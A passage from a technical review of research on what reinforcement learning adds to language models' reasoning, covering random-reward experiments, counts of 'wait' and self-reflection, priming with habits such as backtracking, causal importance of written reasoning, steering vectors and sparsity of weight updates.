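| Mid-training, 50 billion | 20.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 13.8 | 23.5 |

The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before RL, but only the later one improved much with correct rewards. Pretraining had evidently changed the model in a way that did not affect the starting score. That score was measured by always choosing the most likely next token, whereas RL trains on sampled responses. The later checkpoint may have sampled correct answers more often, which would give RL more successes to reinforce. Mao and colleagues matched the checkpoints only on score, so measuring pass@k for both would help test this.

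Random rewards produced large gains only in some of the runs that started from mid-training checkpoints. Of those 96 runs, 15 ended at 50% accuracy or higher, compared with none of the 200 that started from pretraining checkpoints. But 27 of the 96 fell from above 11% to 5% or lower, and average accuracy across all 96 rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%.

The best runs are also a flawed measure of what a model can do without help, because picking them requires the answer key. Mao and colleagues prove that coin-toss rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct, but picking the best of eight finished runs adds some. The mean of all eight avoids this problem because it involves no selection.

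The scores also depend on how the checker reads answers. All 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50% when Mao and colleagues also required the requested answer format, and 11 of them fell to zero, so those models were not learning to follow the instructions better. They may have learned to stop after answering. Some untrained models answered a question and then began writing another one, and the checker could take a number from the new question as the answer. For the last pretraining checkpoint of a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, ignoring this extra text raised the score from 15.5% to 53%. If OLMo-2 often does the same, part of its apparent improvement under either reward could come from stopping sooner.

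### Does a stronger model just make fewer mistakes to reward?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that the effect of random rewards depends on how good the model already is. When most of a model's answers are correct, random rewards reinforce fewer wrong ones, so training does less damage. Stronger models should therefore benefit more often.

To test whether this was enough, Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They used the same responses and the same coin tosses for both, so both checkpoints received the same accidental rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

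| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Before | Mean gain | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the number of mistakes in the responses cannot be the whole explanation. Better responses helped both checkpoints on average, so model strength may still be part of the explanation. The gap between the mean and the best result is again very large, especially in the second row.

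The prompt matters too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. They ran the training 32 times from the last mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% at the start, and the best run reached 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

They take this as evidence that the instruction brings out behaviour that training can then reinforce. That may be true of the best runs, but the average score with the instruction was 17.5%, below the starting score. The instruction made large gains and losses possible, but only four of the 32 runs gained more than 10 points, while eight ended at 5% or lower.

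### What correct rewards add

Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points on MATH-500, but this gap doesn't capture everything that information about correctness contributed, because the two kinds of training changed the model in different ways. Random rewards made it use code for more problems. Correct rewards did too at first, but later reduced its use of code to below the starting level as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Correct rewards also still worked when Shao and colleagues withheld them from responses that used Python.

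The difference is much larger on problems where familiar habits and memorized answers help less. Correct rewards produced steady gains on the new arithmetic expressions, where random rewards did not. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, correct rewards raised average accuracy by 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. (The correct-reward runs also left out a small extra term in the training objective, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.)

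Random rewards therefore show that some improvement needs no information about correctness, and that a large gain on a familiar benchmark can come mostly from a change in how often the model uses methods it already has. They do not show that correct rewards teach nothing. The gains from correct rewards do not show that RL created a new ability either, because correct rewards could just be better at finding and strengthening what the base model already does. Random rewards are most useful as a control, so a study that claims RL taught a model to reason should report the same model's average gain from random rewards over many runs.

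## Where backtracking and self-checking come from

If outcome-based RL created new search, it might show in what a model writes. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero began to reconsider its own reasoning during training. In one example, an intermediate version of the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem, writes "wait" and goes back over its steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". The researchers had given the model no examples of reflection, so they attributed the new behavior to reinforcement learning.

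*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, repeats this account, describing self-verification and reflection as emerging "organically". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how R1 reasons, finds that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce this kind of reconsideration. Because these words are easy to count, they have become a popular measure of reflection.

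DeepSeek tracked ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became several times more frequent during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for response length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct responses to a set of mathematics questions averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for its base model. If the ten words made up the same share of the text as before, they would still appear eight times as often per response. The two comparisons may not cover the same questions, so this ratio cannot correct DeepSeek's counts exactly, but length alone could explain much of the rise.

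Scientific American reports that DeepSeek later made its descriptions less anthropomorphic in response to comments from the reviewers of the *Nature* version.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Earlier studies had found self-reflection in the base models behind open imitations of R1-Zero, but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 questions from the MATH dataset, using DeepSeek's prompt, and a fair number of its responses already contained self-reflection. In one response about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another, it writes that there may be an error and that it will check the problem's conditions again.

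DeepSeek-V3-Base is a good test case because some other base models may have seen a lot of text formatted as questions and answers. Of the six models Liu and colleagues tested, it was the least likely to answer a question when given no instructions, which suggests it had learned mainly to continue documents. Its reflection probably came from the worked reasoning in its pretraining data.

Liu and colleagues identified reflection by combining a keyword search for 15 expressions, such as "recheck" and "think again", with classifications by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Each method made mistakes on its own. For example, the keyword search flagged a response containing "check again", although the phrase was part of a plan to try the next number and not a revision.

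Their results are less informative about how often the base model reflects. They counted a question if at least one of eight responses contained reflection. If a model reflected in only 5% of its responses, about 34% of questions would still count. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the experiment is compatible with a large increase during training. It does show that reflection was present before the R1-Zero run.

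Liu and colleagues also question whether longer responses show growing reflection. DeepSeek's original GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 100-token response gets a push of −0.01, but each token in a 1,000-token response gets only −0.001. Training therefore discourages wrong responses less strongly when they are long. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, a 1.5B model's wrong responses became much shorter and its accuracy did not suffer. Some of the extra length that people took for deeper reasoning may have come from the division by length.

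### Priming a model that lacks the habits

A habit that exists before RL might still contribute nothing to what RL achieves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this with the number game Countdown in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They looked for four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. With the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 35, a player who backtracks might try 7 × 4 + 9, get 37 and abandon it. A player who works backwards would notice that 35 is 7 × 5 and make the 5 from 9 − 4.

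Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same RL training, and Qwen improved far more. Qwen had shown the four habits before RL, while Llama mostly had not. They then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on a small set of worked examples containing the habits, and repeated the RL. The primed Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Priming worked about equally well when the examples ended in wrong answers, so its benefit did not come from teaching Llama correct solutions.

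Gandhi and colleagues conclude that habits such as backtracking are a cause of improvement under RL. The priming experiment supports this better than the comparison between Qwen and Llama does, because those two models differ in many other ways. RL also seems to be a poor source of such habits. Llama trained on the same game with the same reward as Qwen, and backtracking would have helped it, but it did not develop the habits well enough to catch up. However, the experiments used only one game and two small models, and a longer run might have ended differently. Gandhi and colleagues also expect the habits that RL strengthens to depend heavily on the task.

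The examples can come from the model itself rather than a stronger one. *SkillFactory* describes a way to prime a model with its own responses, rearranged to show skills such as checking an answer or trying again by another method. For instance, placing a failed attempt before a successful one would give an example of retrying. A model can therefore be capable of the individual steps of a search procedure but need some training other than RL to put them in order.

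### Tracing "wait" through training

Kou and colleagues asked at what stage of training a model starts to write "wait". They counted the word in 120 models' solutions to MATH-500 problems and treated it as absent if it appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens.

Eighteen of the models came from zero-RL runs on nine base models that lacked the word. These base models were from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5B to 32B parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs. The table compares some of these runs with other kinds of training.

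| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner (Qwen3-4B) | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
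| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL after mid-training | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other reflective expressions did not replace it. In Kou and colleagues' own training runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost no sentences opened with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check", and when a sentence did open with a word on their list of revision words, it was nearly always "however".

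Part of the median accuracy gain must come from adapting to a prompt, because Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% before training, depending on whose prompt and settings Kou and colleagues used. But the SimpleRL-Zoo run started from the highest of those scores and still gained 33 points without adopting the word.

Kou and colleagues also excluded runs if the accuracy they measured was not close enough to the published accuracy. They added this rule after seeing low scores for the first models outside the Qwen family. This could have biased the count, but it seems not to have, since including those runs gives 22 out of 23.

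These results show that counting "wait" is a poor way to measure search. The trained models either searched without using the word or became much more accurate without searching more. The count would not distinguish between these explanations or reflect the improvement in accuracy.

### The exception

General-Reasoner, trained on Qwen3-4B-Base, is the only one of the 18 runs in which the word appeared during RL. The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it more than a hundred times as often, mostly to introduce corrections. With the same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, the word's frequency ended just below the threshold. It also ended just below the threshold with a different recipe on the 4B model, after a brief rise early in training.

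Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. Qwen's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text late in pretraining, though it is unclear whether this included the kind of long reasoning in which "wait" is common. RL can reinforce even a very rare word if responses containing it succeed more often. A run that samples a billion tokens would produce about 2,300 uses of a word that appears once in 434,190 tokens. The exception therefore fits the sharpening view, but it also shows that sharpening can make a habit common even if a normal-sized test of the base model would probably have missed it.

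### Where the word enters, and what RL does next

OLMo-3's developers released saved copies of the model from each stage of training, which let Kou and colleagues find when "wait" became common. It was rare throughout pretraining and about a hundred times as common after mid-training, which used data that included written reasoning from other models. A human panel judged 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 during pretraining. These comparisons show the stage at which the change happened but not which documents caused it, and other data changed at the same time.

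Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which are records of a model's step-by-step working, has a similar effect. Of 14 models that lacked the word before this training, 13 adopted it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, uses "but" and "perhaps" instead, so models seem to pick up whichever expressions their training examples contain. The word is now common in base models too, including all four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested. Finding it after RL on one of those models would therefore not show where it came from.

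If a base model already uses the word, RL can make it much more common. The developers' zero-RL run on OLMo-3 raised its rate from about 5 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17, and a run on MiMo-7B raised it by about a third. But the effect depends on the training recipe. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps using GRPO without a KL penalty, the rate fell by 19%, whereas it had risen by 58% at the same step in the developers' run.

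The rise in OLMo-3 does not follow problem difficulty either. On AIME 2024, the rate went from 5.03 to 7.37, but on the much easier school problems in GSM8K it went from 4.62 to 17.10. The word "Wait" also became more of a verbal habit. On one problem, the model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" before RL and "Wait, 2 is 2/1" afterwards, restating something that was already right.

RL can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with "Wait", and the model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it did not appear once in 3 million tokens, although accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Raising the token limit gave almost the same result, which suggests that pressure to write shorter responses was not the main cause. About half of the fine-tuned model's responses had exceeded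 the original limit and so earned no reward.

This seems to conflict with the priming experiment, in which added habits helped RL. The tasks may explain the difference. Countdown requires trial and error, so a model that backtracks will succeed more often. On MATH, a model that already knows the standard methods can often write a direct solution, and sentences that begin with "Wait" may just use up tokens. Gandhi and colleagues' examples also contained actual backtracking, whereas the 512 solutions may have taught little more than a way to begin sentences.

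### A word, a revision and a better answer

A model can write "wait" without changing anything, and it can also revise its work without using the word. In one response that Yue and colleagues printed, a 7B base model got a negative number of residents and started again, which was certainly a revision. Revision can also replace a right step with a wrong one. To connect "wait" with search, we need evidence that the model uses it when something is wrong, then reconsiders, and gets better answers as a result.

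Kou and colleagues tested the first link by giving OLMo-3 partial solutions to continue. Some were correct, and others were copies with an arithmetic error inserted. They recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| OLMo-3 7B | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The base model already responded to errors, and RL made it considerably more sensitive to them. Kou and colleagues measure sensitivity with d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

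d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero would mean the word appears equally often whether or not there is an error. For "wait", d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more common.

This is the best evidence in the study that RL improved self-checking and did more than make a verbal habit more common, but it comes from one training run and covers only inserted arithmetic errors. Sensitivity changed much less in another version of OLMo-3, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before RL.

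After RL, "wait" is a better sign of an error, but false alarms are still common. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with about 24% after RL.

The evidence on whether "Wait" leads to revision is weaker. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait" or "Next" after correct steps and used a language model to judge whether the continuation revised the step. By the judge's labels, the RL-trained model revised the step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next", compared with 11.7% and 5.0% for the base model. But the judge agreed poorly with human labels on this task. A second measure, which looked for changed values, also failed when they checked it, so they consider the test inconclusive.

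Automated judges can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues compared two judges with a panel of human experts on 60 sentences, some written by OLMo-3's base model and some from late in RL. These are the estimated shares of sentences that revise something:

| Who labelled the sentences | Base model | Late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
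| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The first judge's labels agreed moderately well with the panel's on individual sentences, but it often labelled the base model's writing as revision where the experts found none. When real revisions are rare, false positives can outnumber them even at a modest error rate. This is a problem for much of the research on reflection, including Gandhi and colleagues' study, which also relied on a language model to label behaviour. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk somewhat by requiring a keyword search and a judge to agree.

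The human labels suggest that RL made OLMo-3 revise more often, which counts against the idea that only its vocabulary changed. But 60 sentences is a very small sample, and the 95% interval for the later figure is 4.4% to 36.0%.

### Does written revision change the answer?

Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero's responses are more accurate when it reflects. They chose questions on which the model sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate.

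This weak link does not show that reflection is useless. A model may reflect mainly when it is struggling. Suppose it solves a question directly in 70 of 100 responses, makes a mistake in the other 30, and reflects only in those 30. If reflection corrects 15 of the mistakes, the responses with reflection will be right half the time and those without it all the time. Reflection would appear to lower accuracy while raising it from 70% to 85%. Responses with and without reflection are also likely to tie on easy questions, where R1-Zero is nearly always right either way. A better test would remove the reflection from a response and let the model continue. Kou and colleagues mention earlier work that suppressed words such as "wait" in RL-trained models and found little loss, but a model can still revise its answer without using those words.

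A more basic possibility is that the model settles on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning, is

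CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before it reasons and 0.9 throughout, CIR is zero. If the probability stays near 0.1 until the last few lines, CIR is high.

Yu and colleagues applied outcome-based RL to an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out the intermediate matrices.

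To check that the reasoning was unnecessary, the researchers trained copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where the written reasoning had little causal importance and another model could not work out the answer from it, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the ones trained to reason. On tasks where the reasoning scored well by either measure, the copies trained to reason did about 18 points better. Outcome-based RL therefore does not guarantee that a model uses the reasoning it writes, but on some tasks that reasoning helps.

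Countdown was one of the tasks on which causal importance rose during training, as we would expect if the model finds its answer by trying combinations on the page. This agrees with Setlur and colleagues' finding that RL increases the number of equations a model tries. Across all tasks, though, causal importance tended to be higher after RL where it had been higher before. For eight tasks on which reasoning had almost no causal importance, Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 64 solutions from a stronger model before RL. Causal importance then reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the solutions. As in the priming experiment, RL made better use of written reasoning when other training had supplied it first.

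The measure covers all of a model's reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of revising. It can also understate the value of a check, because the probability barely changes when a model rechecks a correct answer and keeps it, even though the same check might have caught an error on another attempt. The starting models were instruction-tuned, and a base model might respond differently.

### Emergence without a base rate

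Tang and colleagues report that Ring-Zero, their trillion-parameter zero-RL model, began to check its own work. Their report resembles DeepSeek's original claim, and neither includes a count of how often the base model already did this. Scale might matter, since the largest zero-RL run that Kou and colleagues examined had 32B parameters. But DeepSeek-V3-Base, the closest precedent, is also very large, and it reflected before any RL.

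Finding the missing rate would take a fairly large sample. In Qwen3-4B-Base, "wait" appeared once in 434,190 tokens. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of something that rare, researchers would have to sample about 1.3 million tokens, or about 2,600 responses if the base model's responses average 500 tokens. They would need to use the same prompt and token limit as for the trained model, report the rate per token, and have people check a sample of the apparent revisions. They should also insert errors into partial solutions and measure how often each model corrects them, because a base model that rarely writes out checks of its work may still detect errors.

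## What reinforcement learning changes inside the network

A base model might represent its own mistakes without acting on them, which its output alone would not reveal. Researchers therefore also study the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. If the parts of a reasoning procedure already exist before RL, training may only have to make the model use them.

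### Steering vectors

For every token, each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list can be treated as a point in space, and some behaviours turn out to correspond to a direction in that space. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages:

steering vector = mean activation where the behaviour occurs − mean activation overall

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) just before a model backtracks and (1, 1) overall. The steering vector would be the difference, (2, 0). If adding this vector to the model's activations as it writes makes it backtrack more, and subtracting the vector makes it backtrack less, then the vector's direction helps cause backtracking.

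*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found such directions in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 50 new tasks, adding vectors along these directions increased behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. But these models had already learned to reason at length, so the experiment did not show whether their base models had the same directions.

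### Combining a base model with a trained one

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a trained model's performance by steering its base model. They did this for nine pairs of models:

1. **Grouping behaviours.** The trained model answered about 12,000 questions on many subjects. The researchers averaged its activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation using a few recurring patterns. This gave 5 to 15 categories per model, which a language model then named, for example "Problem Decomposition" and "Answer Declaration".
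2. **Finding vectors for the base model.** The base model read the trained model's responses to about 9,800 other questions. Wherever its first choice of next token differed from the token in the response, the researchers noted the category. They then trained one vector per category to push the base model towards the trained model's token. A small added network set the strength of each push.
3. **Deciding when to steer.** Both models then processed each new response together. If they agreed on the next token, the hybrid wrote it. If they disagreed, the trained model's activations selected a category, and the base model chose the token with that category's vector added.

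The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the hybrid recovers:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (trained score − base score)

On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, its RL-trained version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%. The hybrid thus recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points gained through RL, or about 60%. The RL-trained models in the table are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which was trained with zero-RL.

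| Base model | Training | GSM8K recovery | MATH-500 recovery | Other MATH problems, recovery | Tokens steered on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12.0% |
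| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning, then RL (QwQ) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Recovery averaged about 76% for the RL-trained models. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, which matches the average of the first two benchmarks, but the average across all three is about 8%. Recovery is also much higher for the RL pair at 32B, which is the fairest comparison because every pair at that size has the same base model.

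Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours themselves. This agrees with the repeated-sampling results, in which distillation expanded the range of problems a model could solve but RL usually did not.

The "when, not how" account works best where RL improved the model least. On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered the largest share of the gap for the 0.5B model, which had gained only 9 points from RL, compared with 35 points for the 32B model. For the 7B and 32B RL pairs, the hybrid recovered only about half of the gap on the two sets of MATH problems, well below the 76% average.

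Differences in prompts may also have contributed to the gap. The base models got only the question, while the trained models also got an instruction to reason step by step. Since changing the prompt alone can raise a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by almost 20 points, a better prompt might have recovered some of what the hybrid did. The study's control experiments did not vary the prompt.

### What the trained model contributes to the hybrid

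The hybrid does not show that the base model could reason this well alone, because the trained model processes every token and determines when to intervene and which category to use. The vectors were also trained on the trained model's responses.

Steering a small share of tokens could in principle supply enough information to dictate the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't. In a 500-token response with 5% of the tokens steered, the choice of positions and of one of ten categories at each could carry up to about 225 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. The steering vectors are probably too simple to carry an elaborate hidden code, but they could plausibly help in a cruder way. If the base model is about to write a wrong digit and the trained model would write a different one, the hybrid steers at exactly that digit. Anything that pushes the base model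 to its second choice might then correct the mistake.

The control experiments show that steering where the models disagree helps, but most of the recovery also requires the right vector. With the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. When the researchers kept the timing but picked categories at random, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%. With random directions in place of the trained vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model. Steering at random positions recovered −8% of the gap for the smaller pair and 28% for the larger one.

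A fixed vector can't contain a method for solving equations, so the base model's later layers must already be able to do much of the work the vector triggers, which is good evidence for the "how" half of the claim. To test whether the base model also contains the "when" information, researchers could replace the trained model's signal with a small classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If recovery stayed high, RL would have much less to add to the base model.

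RL could create new search even if it only teaches a model when to use steps it already has. A model that can propose an equation, check it and start again has all the steps of a search, but it searches well only if it starts again when an attempt is failing. Recognizing that an attempt is failing is the evaluation part of search, so a network that learned to do this during RL would have gained a new procedure.

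One of the study's examples shows this kind of search. The problem asks for the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The unsteered 32B base model gets it wrong. The hybrid first arrives at 1, writes that this seems too low, and tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives the correct answer, 17. It proposes an answer, evaluates it and tries again, although it checks the condition at only three values of x and never proves that 17 is the maximum.

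Most of the steering in the RL pairs was for more routine steps. For the 32B model on MATH-500, 37% of the steering fell under "Performing Calculations". Backtracking and checking were not among the three most-used categories for any of the RL-trained models, although "Case-by-Case Evaluation" came third for the 32B model. Categories for self-prompting and checking in were more prominent in QwQ and two of the distilled models, where recovery was poor. The high recovery for RL is therefore much stronger evidence about calculating and organizing a solution than about search.

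### A backtracking direction before training

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it distilled from R1. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces, which the distilled model had generated. For each model, they computed a steering vector from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracked, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

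The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as effectively as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). But neither vector made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something that could trigger backtracking, but only the distilled model used it to backtrack.

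This may also help explain why steering recovered almost nothing for the same pair of models in the hybrid experiment. If fine-tuning created the connection between the representation and the behaviour, adding a vector to the base model would activate the representation without producing the behaviour.

It is unclear what the direction represents. It does not simply raise the probability of "wait". Ward and colleagues found it active throughout the text, including where no backtracking followed, and they think it is one of several signals that work together. They measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm", which are imperfect signs of revision. Adding random noise also made "wait" somewhat more common, though their vector had a much larger effect.

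The experiment covers one distilled model and no RL-trained ones. If RL works in a similar way, backtracking is partly old and partly new, because the base model already has the representation but it only affects behaviour after training.

### How many weights change

Researchers can also compare the network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, before and after RL. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights. In R1-Zero, it changed 14%. Ordinary fine-tuning changed 85% to 94%.

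They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the originals. In one run, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original, though that run's reward model also scored intermediate steps. The researchers also had to finish the full run to learn which weights to train.

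Much of the sparsity in these results comes from how computers store the weights. This weakens the support they seem to give the sharpening view, which is that a small edit suggests most of the ability was already there. Models commonly use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero training signal at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. A change to a weight w is lost in rounding if it is smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical RL step is about 0.000003. Training keeps a more precise copy in which such steps add up, but it would take about 26 of them in the same direction to change the 16-bit value.

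The count also depends on what qualifies as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.000005 could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test that scales with the size of the weight:

| Model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| UloRL (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | RL | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, trained by Zhu and colleagues | RL | 79.7% |
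| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 53.8% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | RL | 38.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | RL | 36.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 2.8% |

RL still changed fewer weights than fine-tuning did, but the long ProRL runs changed more than 60% of the weights. ProRL also provided some of the best evidence that RL can expand a model's capabilities, so shorter runs don't show that RL can make only small edits. Most of the apparent sparsity in the weight changes disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

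Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses, without RL, left about 91% of its weights unchanged, so small updates seem to result partly from training on text that the model already finds likely.

Separate RL runs from the same starting model tend to change the same weights. Across five runs, the overlap in one layer was about 0.58 (on a 0 to 1 scale), compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different runs do not move the weights in a shared direction. The starting model influences which weights change, but the runs do not appear to converge on a single change that produces reasoning.

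### How much of the update matters

An update can touch many weights and still have a simple structure. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, and the change to each matrix, ΔW, is a sum of components that mathematicians call rank-1. The largest has the form σuvᵀ. If x is the input to that part of the network, this component adds

σ(v · x)u

to the output. In other words, it measures how strongly the input points along v and pushes the output along u by a proportional amount. This is similar to a steering vector that the network applies to itself, with v determining when and u determining what.

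*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test that keeps only the largest component of each matrix's update and scales it to the full update's size. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models simplified this way reasoned almost as well as the fully trained ones.

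Ye and colleagues then applied the simplification during training, replacing the accumulated update with its rank-1 version every ten steps. They tested this with a Qwen model on Countdown and a Llama model on school word problems. The training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on the test problems was only slightly lower. They suggest that the discarded part of the update mostly fits the training problems, which would agree with the sharpening view's account of lost coverage. That connection is speculative, because they did not measure pass@k in this experiment.

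The discarded components are not useless. For Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, keeping only the largest component had these effects on other abilities:

| Test | Full update | Largest component only |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 53.4% | 46.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| Harder knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| Safety questions (SafetyBench) | 86.6% | 82.2% |

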